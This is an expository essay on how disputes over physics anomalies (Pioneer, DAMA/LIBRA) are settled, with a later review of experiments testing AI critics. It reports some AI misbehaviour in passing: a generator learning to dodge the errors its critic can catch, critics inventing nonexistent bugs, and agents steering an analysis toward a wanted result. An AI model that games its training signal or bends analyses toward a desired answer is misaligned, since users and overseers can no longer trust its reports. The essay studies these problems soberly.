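The early evidence seemed to count against the heat explanation. Anderson and colleagues described the drift as constant and found that the data did not support the proposed thermal models. But they had only 11.5 years of data. The heat would have fallen by just 9 percent in that time, and the uncertainty on the acceleration was 15 percent. This comparison is rough, because part of that uncertainty would have shifted the whole series up or down without hiding a trend. A critic who had bet on a visible decline in those years would have lost 1/4 for an explanation that was probably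 correct. Before accepting such a bet, the judge should work out how often the signature would show up if the critic were right. If it would not show up often, its absence means little, and the parties should wait for better data.

Bertolami and Francisco (2008), in *Estimating radiative momentum transfer through a thermal analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly*, noted that the data were consistent with a decline in the anomalous acceleration with a time constant longer than 70 years. That range included the decline expected from plutonium decay, but also no decline at all. Four years later, Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, built a detailed computer model of the two craft from the old design documents. They added the temperature and power readings that the Pioneers had sent back, and calculated the push that heat would exert on Pioneer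 10 at various distances from the Sun. Its size, direction and change over time were all similar to the anomaly's.

Modellers could steer a model that complicated to the answer they wanted, so Turyshev and colleagues estimated the strength of the recoil twice, once from the thermal model and once from the Doppler tracking alone. The two estimates did not differ significantly, and the team concluded that no anomalous acceleration remained. At that point the signature rule gives a reward of 1 for thermal recoil, seven years after the prediction of a 21 percent decline. Slava Turyshev had also helped report the anomaly, so here, as with OPERA, the explanation came from the claimant's side.

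"No significant difference" leaves some room for an unexplained remainder. According to *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015), the best estimate in the thermal work was that heat accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, with enough uncertainty that it could easily account for all of it. The remaining 20 percent may be nothing, but a determined claimant could keep arguing that it needs another explanation. The 2015 paper itself calls the anomaly a mystery until a new deep-space mission measures it again. It averages the 80 percent with an earlier estimate of 6 ± 6 percent to get 12.1 ± 5.7 percent.

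That average is hard to defend. The 80 percent estimate had an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points, so the usual weighting gives the earlier estimate eleven times as much influence. Yet the two disagree by 3.5 times their combined uncertainty, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Press's method for the Hubble constant is meant for this situation, where a result could dominate the average just because its stated uncertainty is small. The later estimate also used the spacecraft's own records, which is a better reason to prefer it than any averaging formula.

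### Why these are not a fair sample

Two of these three anomalies had mundane causes, but we can't infer from that how many anomalies do. Physicists remember OPERA because the team announced its result and the press took it up. If someone had tightened the connector at the end of 2008, before the team recorded the neutrinos it analyzed, the team would have published an unremarkable speed, and nobody would list the connector as a case history. The fast oscillator is probably more typical of hidden errors. It isn't famous in its own right, and the team found it while looking for something else. Surveys such as Bailey's are a far better guide to how common such faults are.

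The searches also look more orderly in hindsight than they were. People tend to stop looking for faults once they get the answer they expected. OPERA's corrected result agreed with the speed of light, and other experiments supported it, but an error that happened to push a result towards the expected value would have attracted much less attention.

Individual cases are still useful for seeing how a dispute ends. In all three, at least two explanations gave roughly the right number for the original anomaly, so arguing about that number could not settle which was correct. Researchers had to find another quantity for which the explanations predicted different values. For OPERA and the Pioneers, much of the evidence was already in muon logs and old telemetry, where a critic with access and patience could have found it. People retell these cases partly because the disputes were more or less resolved,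 whereas nobody has yet found the error behind the DAMA result, if there is one.

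## The DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal and its proposed mundane explanations

The DAMA detectors ran from 1995 to 2024 in the same laboratory as OPERA. They recorded a yearly signal, which Hooper attributed to an unknown error, and its significance grew from 6.3 to 13.7 sigma. The DAMA team believes the signal comes from dark matter, which is unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. In 2025 two similar experiments gave other physicists strong grounds for rejecting that interpretation, but they did not show what DAMA had been recording instead.

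### Ten more flashes a day

The larger of the two detectors, DAMA/LIBRA, held 25 sodium iodide crystals weighing about 250 kg in all. When a particle strikes an atom in a crystal, the crystal gives off a faint flash. Light sensors called photomultipliers record its brightness, which indicates how much energy the particle deposited. Most flashes come from ordinary radioactivity. The team looked for a flash rate that changed with the time of year, rather than trying to pick out the flashes that dark matter might have caused.

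Such a change should exist because the solar system is moving through the galaxy's dark matter while the Earth circles the Sun at 30 km per second. The Earth's motion adds to the Sun's in early June and subtracts from it in early December, so more dark matter should pass through the crystals in June. DAMA was testing a prediction that physicists had made in the 1980s, before the experiment existed.

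Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Dark Matter*, report that at energies of 2 to 6 keV (thousand electronvolts), the rate of flashes rises and falls by 0.0101 ± 0.0007 counts per day for each kilogram of crystal and each keV of energy. Across the whole detector, that is about ten more flashes a day than average at the peak and ten fewer at the trough. The pattern has persisted for 22 yearly cycles. It peaks on 23 May, give or take four days, which is ten days earlier than expected, or 2.4 times the uncertainty. The team regards this as good agreement, and some models of the galaxy allow a slightly different date.

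### The claimants' standard

Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2008), in *First results from DAMA/LIBRA and the combined results with DAMA/NaI*, listed six features that a dark matter signal should have:

1. The rate follows a cosine curve.
2. The period is one year.
3. The peak falls around 2 June.
4. The effect appears only at low energies.
5. It appears only in single-hit events, in which just one crystal flashes. Dark matter interacts so rarely that a particle would almost never hit two.
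6. In the usual models of the galaxy, its amplitude is at most about 7 percent, though some other models allow more.

The DAMA/LIBRA team wrote that a mundane cause must have all these features at once and also account for the whole measured amplitude. It's not enough to point out that many things vary with the seasons. The team said nobody had found or even suggested a cause that qualified, and repeated this in 2022.

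Features 4 and 5 are controls. The yearly variation was −0.0004 ± 0.0006 in the same units when several crystals flashed together, and 0.0004 ± 0.0010 at 6 to 14 keV. Both are consistent with zero. A seasonal change in radioactivity or stray neutrons should have shown up in at least one of these controls.

The team also set a limit on how much each suspected cause could contribute. The last column compares these limits with the amplitude reported in 2022.

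| Suspected cause | Largest contribution (counts per day per kg per keV) | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Radon gas | 0.0000025 | 0.02% |
| Temperature | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Electronic noise | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Drifting energy scale | 0.0002 | 2% |
| Changing detection efficiency | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Other background radiation | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Muons | 0.00003 | 0.3% |

Muons were a plausible explanation because the number that get through the mountain rises by about 2 percent in summer. Bernabei and colleagues estimated how many neutrons the muons would knock out of the surrounding material and how many of those would cause flashes. Even with generous assumptions, the effect was more than 300 times too small to explain the signal. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, review other proposals, including helium leaking into the photomultipliers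 and a delayed glow in the crystals after a muon passes. Although they work on rival experiments, they agree that none of these is likely to produce the right amplitude and phase year after year.

### Is the standard fair?

If the limits in the table are right, the causes it lists cannot explain the signal even together, because the limits total only about 6 percent of it.

An unlisted cause is harder to exclude, partly because the six features are not independent. A judge should therefore not treat them as six separate coincidences that a mundane cause would need. Photomultipliers produce false flashes, mostly at the lowest energies and practically never in two crystals at once. Any fault in how the team removed this noise would produce a signal with features 4 and 5, and neither control would reveal it. The fault would still have to produce a peak every spring for two decades, and the team's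 limit on noise, which comes from monitoring the raw count rate, is evidence against it.

The requirement to explain the full amplitude is also too strict if each cause has to meet it alone. A critic who had found only OPERA's loose connector would have failed, because the fast clock offset part of the connector's effect. It seems fairer to let critics combine causes, as long as they demonstrate each one separately.

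The most serious problem is that, as Martinez and colleagues note, the DAMA team has not made its data public, so nobody else can reproduce the analysis. Critics must match a detailed pattern in data they cannot examine, and the team then cites their failure as evidence for dark matter. Matching the pattern is a reasonable requirement for claiming to have explained the signal, but requiring it of anyone who doubts the signal would shift the burden of proof from the claimants to their critics.

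### A slow drift and a yearly average

One specific explanation, which concerns the data analysis rather than the apparatus, comes close to meeting the standard. To isolate the yearly variation, the DAMA team divided the data into cycles of roughly a year and subtracted each cycle's average rate. Buttazzo, Panci and colleagues pointed out in *Annual modulations from secular variations* (2020) that this subtraction can create a yearly pattern from a background that only drifts.

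Suppose the detector's rate climbs steadily from 600 flashes a day at the start of a cycle to 630 at the end, with no seasonal effect. Subtracting the cycle's average of 615 leaves a rate that climbs from −15 to +15. In the next cycle, the rate climbs from 630 to 660 and the average is 645, so the subtracted rate drops back to −15 and climbs to +15 again. Over many cycles, the subtracted rate forms a sawtooth pattern.

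In general, if the background rises by $B$ per year and each cycle lasts exactly a year, the smooth yearly wave that best fits the sawtooth has an amplitude of

$$\frac{B}{\pi}.$$

In the example, that is $30/\pi$, or about 9.5 flashes a day, almost exactly the size of DAMA's signal. The numbers are realistic, since the average rate Buttazzo and colleagues give for the detector's second phase works out to about 610 flashes a day.

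The critic cannot choose when the wave peaks, because the starting dates of DAMA's cycles and the direction of the background's drift determine it. If the background rises, the subtracted rate is negative in the first half of each cycle and positive in the second, so the best-fitting wave is lowest a quarter of the way through and highest three-quarters of the way through. DAMA's cycles typically began around September, which puts the peak around June. If the background falls, the peak is in December instead. The starting dates were on record before anyone proposed the explanation. The sawtooth is therefore a much better explanation than a vague appeal to "something seasonal", which could peak in any month.

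Buttazzo and colleagues simulated a detector with a rising background and no yearly variation. When they analysed the simulated data as DAMA does, by subtracting yearly averages, a spurious yearly oscillation appeared at 12.7 sigma. It vanished when they subtracted a smooth trend instead.

Both the wave and the sawtooth fitted DAMA's published results acceptably. Chi-squared, which measures misfit, was 118.8 for the wave and 137.1 for the sawtooth, with close to 140 data points. Buttazzo and colleagues call the sawtooth "mildly disfavoured", which seems too weak. If the errors follow bell curves, the data are about 9,000 times as likely under the wave as under the sawtooth. However, this calculation assumes that the background rose in a straight line, and outsiders do not know how it behaved.

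Cycles of different lengths help distinguish the two explanations. Bernabei and colleagues list one cycle that ran for 15 months, until late October 2005, and another that ended less than nine months later. The sawtooth would have peaked in October in the first cycle and in July in the second, while a dark matter wave would have peaked around the beginning of June in both.

A much simpler test is to plot the total rate over time. To fit the DAMA/LIBRA results, the background would have to rise each year by about 21 flashes a day. Over the six cycles of the second phase that Buttazzo and colleagues studied, the total would have grown by about a fifth, which would be obvious on a graph. They asked to see the total rate, which the DAMA/LIBRA team had not published.

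### The right size at the wrong time of year

COSINE-100, a sodium iodide experiment in South Korea, could at least test the arithmetic behind the explanation. Its background was known to be falling, mainly because radioactive lead and tritium in the crystals were decaying, so the explanation implied that applying DAMA's method to COSINE-100's data would produce a false wave peaking near December.

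Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues (2022), in *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*, applied DAMA's method to three years of COSINE-100 data. When they modelled the background as a smooth curve, the yearly modulation was 0.0048 ± 0.0055, consistent with zero. When they used yearly averages instead, it was −0.044 ± 0.006, a 7-sigma result, with the minus sign indicating a winter peak. They then scaled COSINE's background to DAMA's level and simulated DAMA's cycles. This produced a false modulation with an amplitude of 0.0098, very close to the one DAMA reports, but with almost the opposite phase.

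Buttazzo and colleagues were probably wrong that yearly averaging accounts for DAMA's signal, though they were right about what the method can do. DAMA's average rate fell between its first and second phases, and Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the same kinds of decay caused the drop. If so, yearly averaging made the signal look smaller than it was.

Adhikari and colleagues also found that selecting flashes with DAMA's type of filter kept extra events below 2 keV that COSINE's own filter classed as photomultiplier noise. DAMA's detectors may not have had this problem, but the result gives critics a more specific reason to suspect DAMA's noise removal.

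In their 2022 reply, Bernabei and colleagues correctly said that a decaying background can only produce a wave of the wrong sign. They also argued that their crystals differ from COSINE's because they were made from different powders and had been underground for decades. To rule out a rising background, they repeated the analysis with a background that could change over time and got nearly the same wave. They also looked for a false wave at energies above the signal and concluded that drift could account for at most 0.0015, or 15 percent of the amplitude. That check is persuasive for drift across a wide range of energies, but less so for drift confined to the lowest energies, where noise is worst. Publishing the total rate would have been more convincing than either check.

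James, Rule and colleagues (2024), in *The DAMA/LIBRA signal*, examined the decaying-background version in more detail, using 1,000 simulated copies of the experiment. The false wave again had the wrong phase, and it shrank over the years as the tritium decayed, whereas DAMA's has stayed constant. The chi-squared was 471 for 147 degrees of freedom, where a good fit would be near 147. Even the amplitude matched only if the crystals contained as much tritium as DAMA's published upper limit allowed. Cosmic rays produce tritium in crystals above ground, so James and colleagues estimated the real amount from how long such crystals take to grow and how long the drive to Gran Sasso would have taken. Their estimate was about a third of that limit, which roughly halved the false wave's amplitude.

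A steadily rising background would avoid most of these objections, but James and colleagues dismiss it because it "seems unphysical". This is a little strong, since Buttazzo and colleagues had listed several ways a background might rise, such as helium seeping through the photomultiplier glass or electronics deteriorating with age. But no one has shown that any of them happened at DAMA, and the rise would have had to continue at a similar pace for years, then start again after the team replaced all the photomultipliers.

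Under the signature rule, a critic who proposed the sawtooth explanation would not be rewarded yet. The signature would be a rising total rate, which the judge cannot check without DAMA's records. If the judge accepted COSINE's false wave as the signature, the critic would be rewarded for showing only that the fault is possible, in a detector where it pushes the result in the opposite direction.

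### The same crystals in other laboratories

Detectors made of other materials had been contradicting DAMA for years. According to Martinez and colleagues, the best xenon detectors are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to the standard kind of dark matter particle, and have found none. The DAMA team had its own catch-all explanation. In 2008, Bernabei and colleagues wrote that however many models of dark matter others excluded, many remaining models could still explain the signal, so such exclusions "never will exclude" it.

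Two teams avoided this problem by also using sodium iodide. Any dark matter that makes DAMA's crystals flash should do the same to similar crystals elsewhere, whatever it consists of. ANAIS-112, in a tunnel laboratory at Canfranc, Spain, has 112.5 kg of crystals, and COSINE-100 had 61 kg that were good enough to analyse. Both had several times DAMA's background, so each team added an artificial signal of DAMA's size to simulated data and confirmed that its analysis would recover that signal.

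In 2025, both published results from about six years of data. The table gives the yearly variation that Martinez and colleagues report, in counts per day per tonne per keV.

| Experiment | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

ANAIS-112 alone disagrees with DAMA at about 4 sigma, and COSINE-100 alone disagrees with DAMA at about 3 sigma. Their combined results disagree with DAMA at 4.7 sigma in the wider energy range and 3.5 sigma in the narrower one. ANAIS-112 collected data until January 2026, enough for a test at about 5 sigma, but the 2026 review does not include a result from the full data set.

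By Bailey's count, disagreements of this size are not rare in physics. Here, though, two teams using different electronics and analysis methods agree. They are not fully independent, because the same company made both sets of crystals, and this matters for the one specific objection the claimants still had.

The objection concerns the quenching factor, which is the ratio of the light produced by a recoiling nucleus to the light produced by an electron with the same energy. DAMA measured 0.30 for sodium and 0.09 for iodine, while ANAIS measured about 0.21 and 0.066 in its own crystals. If the crystals differ that much, flashes that DAMA records at 2 to 6 keV would appear at 1.3 to 4 keV in ANAIS. The ANAIS team searched that range and found a variation of 0.0 ± 2.3, which is incompatible with DAMA's at 4.2 sigma, so this specific and testable defense of the dark matter interpretation failed.

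### Measuring how contrived an explanation is

Someone defending the DAMA/LIBRA claim could still propose a form of dark matter that fits all three experiments. Busoni, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter*, worked out how elaborate it would have to be.

They fitted a model of the signal to DAMA's data alone, then to the combined data from ANAIS and COSINE, and finally to all three experiments at once. The third fit must be at least a little worse, because one signal has to serve everyone. In symbols, the extra misfit is

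$$\delta\chi^2=\chi^2_{\text{all}}-\chi^2_{\text{DAMA}}-\chi^2_{\text{others}}.$$

If the experiments are detecting the same thing, the test statistic should roughly equal the number of adjustable parameters in the model. For a fairly general physical model with 11 parameters, it was 51.5, a conflict of 5.1 sigma. Using DAMA's own quenching factors for its data reduced the conflict to 4.6 sigma.

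Busoni and colleagues then dropped the physics and tried arbitrary curves with more and more parameters.

| Adjustable parameters | Extra misfit | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.8 | 5.2 sigma |
| 6 | 36.0 | 4.5 sigma |
| 8 | 35.3 | 4.1 sigma |
| 10 | 30.5 | 3.2 sigma |

The conflict seems to disappear, but the extra misfit hardly changes. Most of the improvement comes from the test, which allows more misfit for each parameter. With only four parameters, an extra misfit of 30.5 would still count as 4.5 sigma. A judge who looked only at the last column might therefore think the case for dark matter had recovered, when the claimant had mainly made the model vaguer.

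With 20 parameters the conflict falls to 2 sigma, but the models that reduce it generally need collisions with sodium to peak in summer and collisions with iodine in winter, or the reverse, so that the two variations nearly cancel. Each variation must then be much larger than the combined one DAMA sees. Since a count of collisions can't be negative, each also needs a steady rate of collisions at least as large as its amplitude, and COSINE's separate measurements of the total rate limit how large that steady rate can be. These models are therefore testable, though contrived, and Busoni and colleagues expect this limit to cause them further trouble.

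A judge could also measure how flexible a critic's explanation is. Someone who blames DAMA's signal on five small faults, each with an adjustable size and date, can fit almost any yearly pattern. The sawtooth explanation needs only a rate of drift for each detector.

### What to pay when nobody knows the cause

A failed replication and a confirmed mundane cause are different kinds of evidence. Physicists had both for OPERA, but they have only failed replications for DAMA. Those failures have made the dark matter interpretation very hard to defend, but they haven't made any particular error much more credible.

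A critic that forecast the null results should receive the forecast reward, even if its only explanation was "unknown error". The reward would be small, since so many physicists expected the same outcome.

The signature reward should not also be given for those results. Suppose one critic blames helium in the photomultipliers, another blames noise and a third blames the yearly averages. All three can correctly predict that ANAIS will see no yearly wave, because any fault confined to DAMA implies that. A judge who accepted this prediction as a signature would have to reward all three critics, though at least two of them may be wrong. A signature must distinguish the named explanation from other mundane explanations as well as from the new effect.

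The judge can keep the signature reward available after the dark matter claim has failed. Otherwise critics have little reason to keep looking for the signal's cause, which may matter to the several teams building new sodium iodide detectors. DAMA has stopped taking data, so much of the remaining evidence is in records that only its team can read. The judge could also give a smaller reward for exposing a real weakness in the method, as Buttazzo and colleagues did, even though correcting it might make DAMA's signal larger.

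The SABRE collaboration plans one sodium iodide detector at Gran Sasso and another in a gold mine in Australia, where the seasons are reversed. Dark matter would produce a June peak in both. If only the Gran Sasso detector records one, the cause is probably local to the site, and a critic who predicted this in advance should earn part of the reward. If neither does, DAMA's own crystals, electronics or analysis would be suspect.

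## Experiments with AI critics

Physicists may wait years for SABRE's results on DAMA, so researchers instead test AI critics on tasks where someone already knows the answer or can look it up, such as finding false statements in biographies or bugs in programs. None of the experiments below gave a critic a result like DAMA's, which experts had tried and failed to explain. The closest were a system that looks for where real data differ from a scientific model's predictions, and an artificial world in which agents encounter five anomalies with one hidden cause.

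### A critic that has to pick one statement

*RLAC* (2025) describes a method for training language models that resembles the signature rule. Two models train against each other. In the main experiment, a generator writes short biographies and a critic looks for mistakes in them.

1. The generator writes a biography.
2. The critic names one statement in it that is probably false.
3. An outside program, the validator, checks that the statement appears in the biography and compares it with Wikipedia.
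4. If the statement is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is true, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.
5. Training makes both models more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned a 1.

The critic gets no reward for an objection that the validator rejects. A catch-all objection such as "There is a mistake somewhere in this biography" gives the validator nothing to look up, so it should fail even when it is true.

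The method made a small open model called Qwen3-8B more accurate at writing eight-sentence biographies. Before training, its biographies averaged 22.5 true statements and 12.0 false ones. Afterwards they averaged 24.3 true and 3.0 false, so 88.9 percent of the statements were true. A rival method that checks every statement reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gain was smaller for computer programs, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The average score on standard coding tests rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran about 40 times as many tests.

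The table shows what happened to a smaller model when the researchers disabled parts of the system.

| Training | True statements | False statements | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| The validator answers at random | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Only the generator learns | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| The generator and the critic both learn | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With a random validator, training made the model slightly worse. With a critic that never learned, the share of true statements was highest, partly because the generator wrote less. By the sixteenth round, about 81 percent of that critic's accusations were wrong. A critic choosing statements at random would have been wrong about 82 percent of the time, since 17.5 percent of the generator's statements in the final test were false. The generator had apparently learned to avoid the errors the critic could detect.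 The critic that kept learning was wrong about 60 percent of the time, much better than chance.

Even so, that critic would lose reward on average under a signature rule with a charge of 1, because it is right only 40 percent of the time. With a charge of 1/4, it would earn an average of 0.25 per accusation. *RLAC* has no charge, and its critic cannot stay silent. This is reasonable when checking an accusation means looking something up on Wikipedia, but not when it means opening a detector.

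The generator's reward would also cause problems in a laboratory. The generator gets a full 1 whenever the critic picks a true statement, even if the next sentence is false. Such luck evens out over thousands of biographies, but a claimant with a single anomaly should not be rewarded just because one critic guessed wrong.

### Knowing that there is a bug and finding it

A critic can know that a flaw exists and still fail to demonstrate it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, 2025) asked AI agents to find inputs that would make incorrect programs from programming competitions fail. Human experts had found such inputs for every program. The best agents did so for fewer than 9 percent, although their ratings suggested that they could solve up to 48 percent of the same problems from scratch. A critic that replied "there is a bug somewhere" would have been right every time, but a rule that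 rewards only demonstrations would have given even the best agents no credit for that answer on more than 91 percent of the programs. The strongest agent named in the paper is o3-mini, from early 2025, and current models would probably do far better.

A critic that doesn't have to demonstrate a flaw can invent one. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4 to criticize computer code, partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone. Because the inserted bugs were known, it was easy to tell whether the critic had found the right one, but this check isn't available for an anomaly whose cause is unknown.

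Published science is a harder test than short programs. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduces SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or a retraction. The best model found only about a fifth of them. The researchers also ran each model eight times, and *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that the models rarely found the same error twice. This suggests a cheap check for a judge, who can ask a critic the same question several times. If it blames the cable once, the clock once and the software once, it is probably guessing. (If it blames the cable every time it may still be wrong, since a model can repeat a mistake.)

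SPOT is closer to real debunking than the programming test because nobody planted its errors. But someone had already found all of them, so it cannot test how a critic would behave when the error is still unknown.

### Turning a criticism into a number

Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, had a language model write its objections as small computer programs. The model reads a description of a dataset and of a scientific model that is supposed to account for it. It then writes a function $T$ that calculates one number from the data, such as how much more radon readings vary in basements than on the first floor. The system uses the scientific model to simulate many datasets, calculates $T$ for each, and finds

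$$p=\frac{\text{number of simulated datasets with } T \text{ at least as large as in the real data}}{\text{number of simulated datasets}}.$$

A very small $p$ means the scientific model hardly ever produces data like the real data in this respect. In most of the experiments, the critic tried 24 functions per dataset, so some would look striking by luck. The system corrects for this by multiplying each $p$ by the number of functions, so with 24 functions the original $p$ has to be below about 0.0004 to be significant at the 1 percent level. A judge could make the same correction for a critic that has checked 24 components.

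A criticism can be correct but too vague to guide a repair, as one experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They generated radon readings that depended on the floor of the house and the uranium in the ground, and gave the critic a model that ignored the floor. They also added two irrelevant columns, for county and soil. Of the critic's 20 objections, 5 were significant. In four of these, the critic identified the floor. In the fifth, it correctly observed that the model got the range of the readings wrong, but gave no reason. When a second AI system tried to repair the model in response to the fifth objection, it added variables indiscriminately. This happened much more often with an ordinary AI critic, which did not have to test its objections.

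The method also rarely raised false alarms. When the simulated data came from the scientific model, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. On real datasets, revising expert-written models based on the critic's objections improved them by more than two standard errors 82 percent of the time.

These discrepancies were real and nobody had planted them, but the critic only found them and did not explain them. A small $p$ shows that the scientific model fails somewhere, but not whether the cause is a new effect or a bad instrument. A critic of a claimed anomaly could instead simulate the experiment with a loose cable added, then check whether the simulation matches features of the real data that it did not use to come up with the loose-cable explanation. This requires a good simulation of the apparatus, which the critic may not have.

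Multiplying $p$ by the number of tests works best when someone fixes that number in advance. Investigators usually prefer to run one test, look at the result and then decide whether to run another. POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, allows this. According to Fa and Culjak, its AI agents design a sequence of falsification tests for a hypothesis and convert each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests.

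An agent starts by deriving something that should appear in the data if the hypothesis is true and should not if it is false. It tests for this and gets a p-value. One standard conversion is

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

If the hypothesis is false, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and $e$ averages 1. Multiplying the e-values from successive tests of a false hypothesis is therefore like making a series of fair bets. Someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, whenever they stop. So the investigator can accept the hypothesis when the product reaches 20, and will accept a false one at most 5 percent of the time.

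For example, a test with $p=0.01$ gives $e=5$. Two such tests give a product of 25, which is enough. If a third test with $p=0.5$ comes between them, its e-value of 0.71 reduces the product to 17.7, which is not enough. The failed test counts against the hypothesis, and the investigator cannot leave it out.

POPPER could test a critic's explanation in this way, with each predicted signature as one test. Fa and Culjak report that it validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But its guarantee covers only errors due to chance. If the bathroom scale reads ten pounds high, every test that uses it will support the hypothesis that the man gained weight, and the product will quickly pass 20. Fa and Culjak mention a similar false positive from POPPER's own results. An agent can find a significant association between a genetic variant and the activity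 of a gene in certain white blood cells, and wrongly conclude that one regulates the other. POPPER works on stored data, so it cannot repeat the measurements with a different instrument.

### When the critic answers "uncertain"

A critic allowed to decline can avoid mistakes by always declining. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested pipelines in which AI agents proposed scientific claims, criticised them and tried to falsify them. It used five models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. Its main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

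Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "uncertain". In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined (zero divided by zero). GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A model that accepts every claim has a rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, so GPT-5.4 may have added very little. A program could produce either pattern without reading the claims.

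The false discovery rate rose for all five models when they repeatedly refined their own work. The benchmark's conclusion that pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases seems too broad for a test of five models, two of which are now old. But the test does show that a critic that is too strict when built on one model may be too lenient when built on another.

"Uncertain" is sometimes the right answer. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) point out in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. Their system breaks a claim into its minimal conditions and checks each one against the evidence before deciding whether to answer. If a critic abstains but identifies which condition lacks evidence, an experimenter at least knows what to measure.

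Setting the confidence threshold more carefully also helps. Kostka and Chudziak, in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, combined several AI fact-checkers and lowered the system's confidence when they disagreed about the facts. They then used a calibration procedure to set how confident the system had to be to accept a claim. With false discoveries limited to 2 percent, the system's recall (the share of true claims it accepted) was 71.7 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for simpler methods. But calibration needs examples with known answers, which are scarce for anomalies.

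The wording of a prompt alone can greatly change how often a critic objects. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Under a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, recognised only 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound and rejected none of the sound ones. Under a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6 percent but also rejected 25.6 percent of the sound ones. An objection under the aggressive prompt is therefore about 2.2 times as likely for an unsound proposal as for a sound one. If 90 percent of proposals were unsound, such an objection would raise the probability that a given proposal is unsound from 90 to about 95 percent, which is useful but much less than the objection's tone might suggest.

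### Five anomalies with one cause

*ULTRADISCOVERY* comes closest to the problem of unexplained anomalies, although its designers know the answer. An AI agent first learns the simple rule that every object in an artificial world works on its own and at its own rate. The rule is exact in the first examples. Then objects in five areas start to break it, and the whole world stalls at regular intervals. The agent has 200 actions, which it can use to take readings, wait, or change objects and see what happens.

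Some objects that look separate are really a single individual, which can act only once per clock tick and has to take turns among its objects. This one law explains all five anomalies. Each anomaly also has a plausible local explanation, such as a shared power supply in one area or a priority list in another, but these are all wrong, or at least miss the point. A critic that dealt with the anomalies one at a time could offer five specific, mundane explanations, and a judge who rewarded plausibility would reward all five while the discovery went unnoticed.

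The researchers scored agents on 18 possible findings, counting a finding only if the agent had both gathered the evidence and written down the conclusion. When the eleven models tested had to work out the hidden law themselves, they abandoned the original rule in 46.1 percent of episodes on average. None of them proposed the hidden individuals, so even when they could tell that the rule was wrong, they could not say what should replace it.

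For five of the models, the researchers then added a procedure based on falsification. The agent had to keep several rival accounts, state what each predicted, and choose tests that could refute some of them. Episodes in which the agent never asked to change anything in the world fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But the number of findings rose by only 0.26 out of 18, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.56, so the true effect may be zero. A much simpler procedure, in which the agent periodically reviewed its own notes, gained 0.23 with about a twentieth of the extra calls to the model.

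Requiring predictions therefore got the agents to run experiments but did little to help them think of the right explanation. The signature rule is limited because, although it can stop a critic from being rewarded for a bad explanation, a critic that has no good explanation will not find one by filling in a prediction.

A stronger model seemed to help more. Claude Fable 5.1, working with Anthropic's own coding tools and without the falsification procedure, averaged 7.6 findings, against 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. It also rewrote the basic variables in 5 of 8 episodes without hints. Because the model and the tools changed together, it is hard to say which made the difference. The experiment also has only one artificial world, no human players for comparison, and no way to credit an idea that an agent had but did not write down.

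An agent can also choose a good test and carry it out badly. *AIGS* (2024) describes an early research system with a separate agent for falsification. Human raters gave its work 1.80 out of 2 for the importance of what it tested, but only 0.95 for correctness. Papers from leading conferences scored 2 on both. A failed test from such an agent is weak evidence about the explanation, which is another reason for someone else to run the test that decides the reward.

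### Analysing an effect away

A critic with access to the data can look for an analysis in which the anomaly disappears, rather than for a fault. Fa and Culjak demonstrated this with vitamin D and depression, and the instructions they gave their two agents show how little prompting this requires.

They told the first agent to use the survey's weights, which correct for the way it sampled people, and to adjust for income, education, body mass and smoking. They told the second to leave the weights out of its main analysis, to adjust for little besides age and sex, and to restrict the sample in some defensible way, perhaps to people with higher incomes. If the result was not the one they wanted, each agent could try one more defensible analysis.

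The two conclusions look contradictory, partly because the agents used different units. The first reported the change in a 27-point depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, and the second reported it per 1 nmol/L. The results in the same units are as follows.

| The agent's goal | Change in score per 10 nmol/L | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| To find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
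| To find no association | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The second agent's interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second agent did not refute the first. The second agent's estimate was closer to zero, but its interval was about 2.4 times as wide as the first agent's. If the true effect were −0.045, an analysis this imprecise would fail to detect it about 64 percent of the time.

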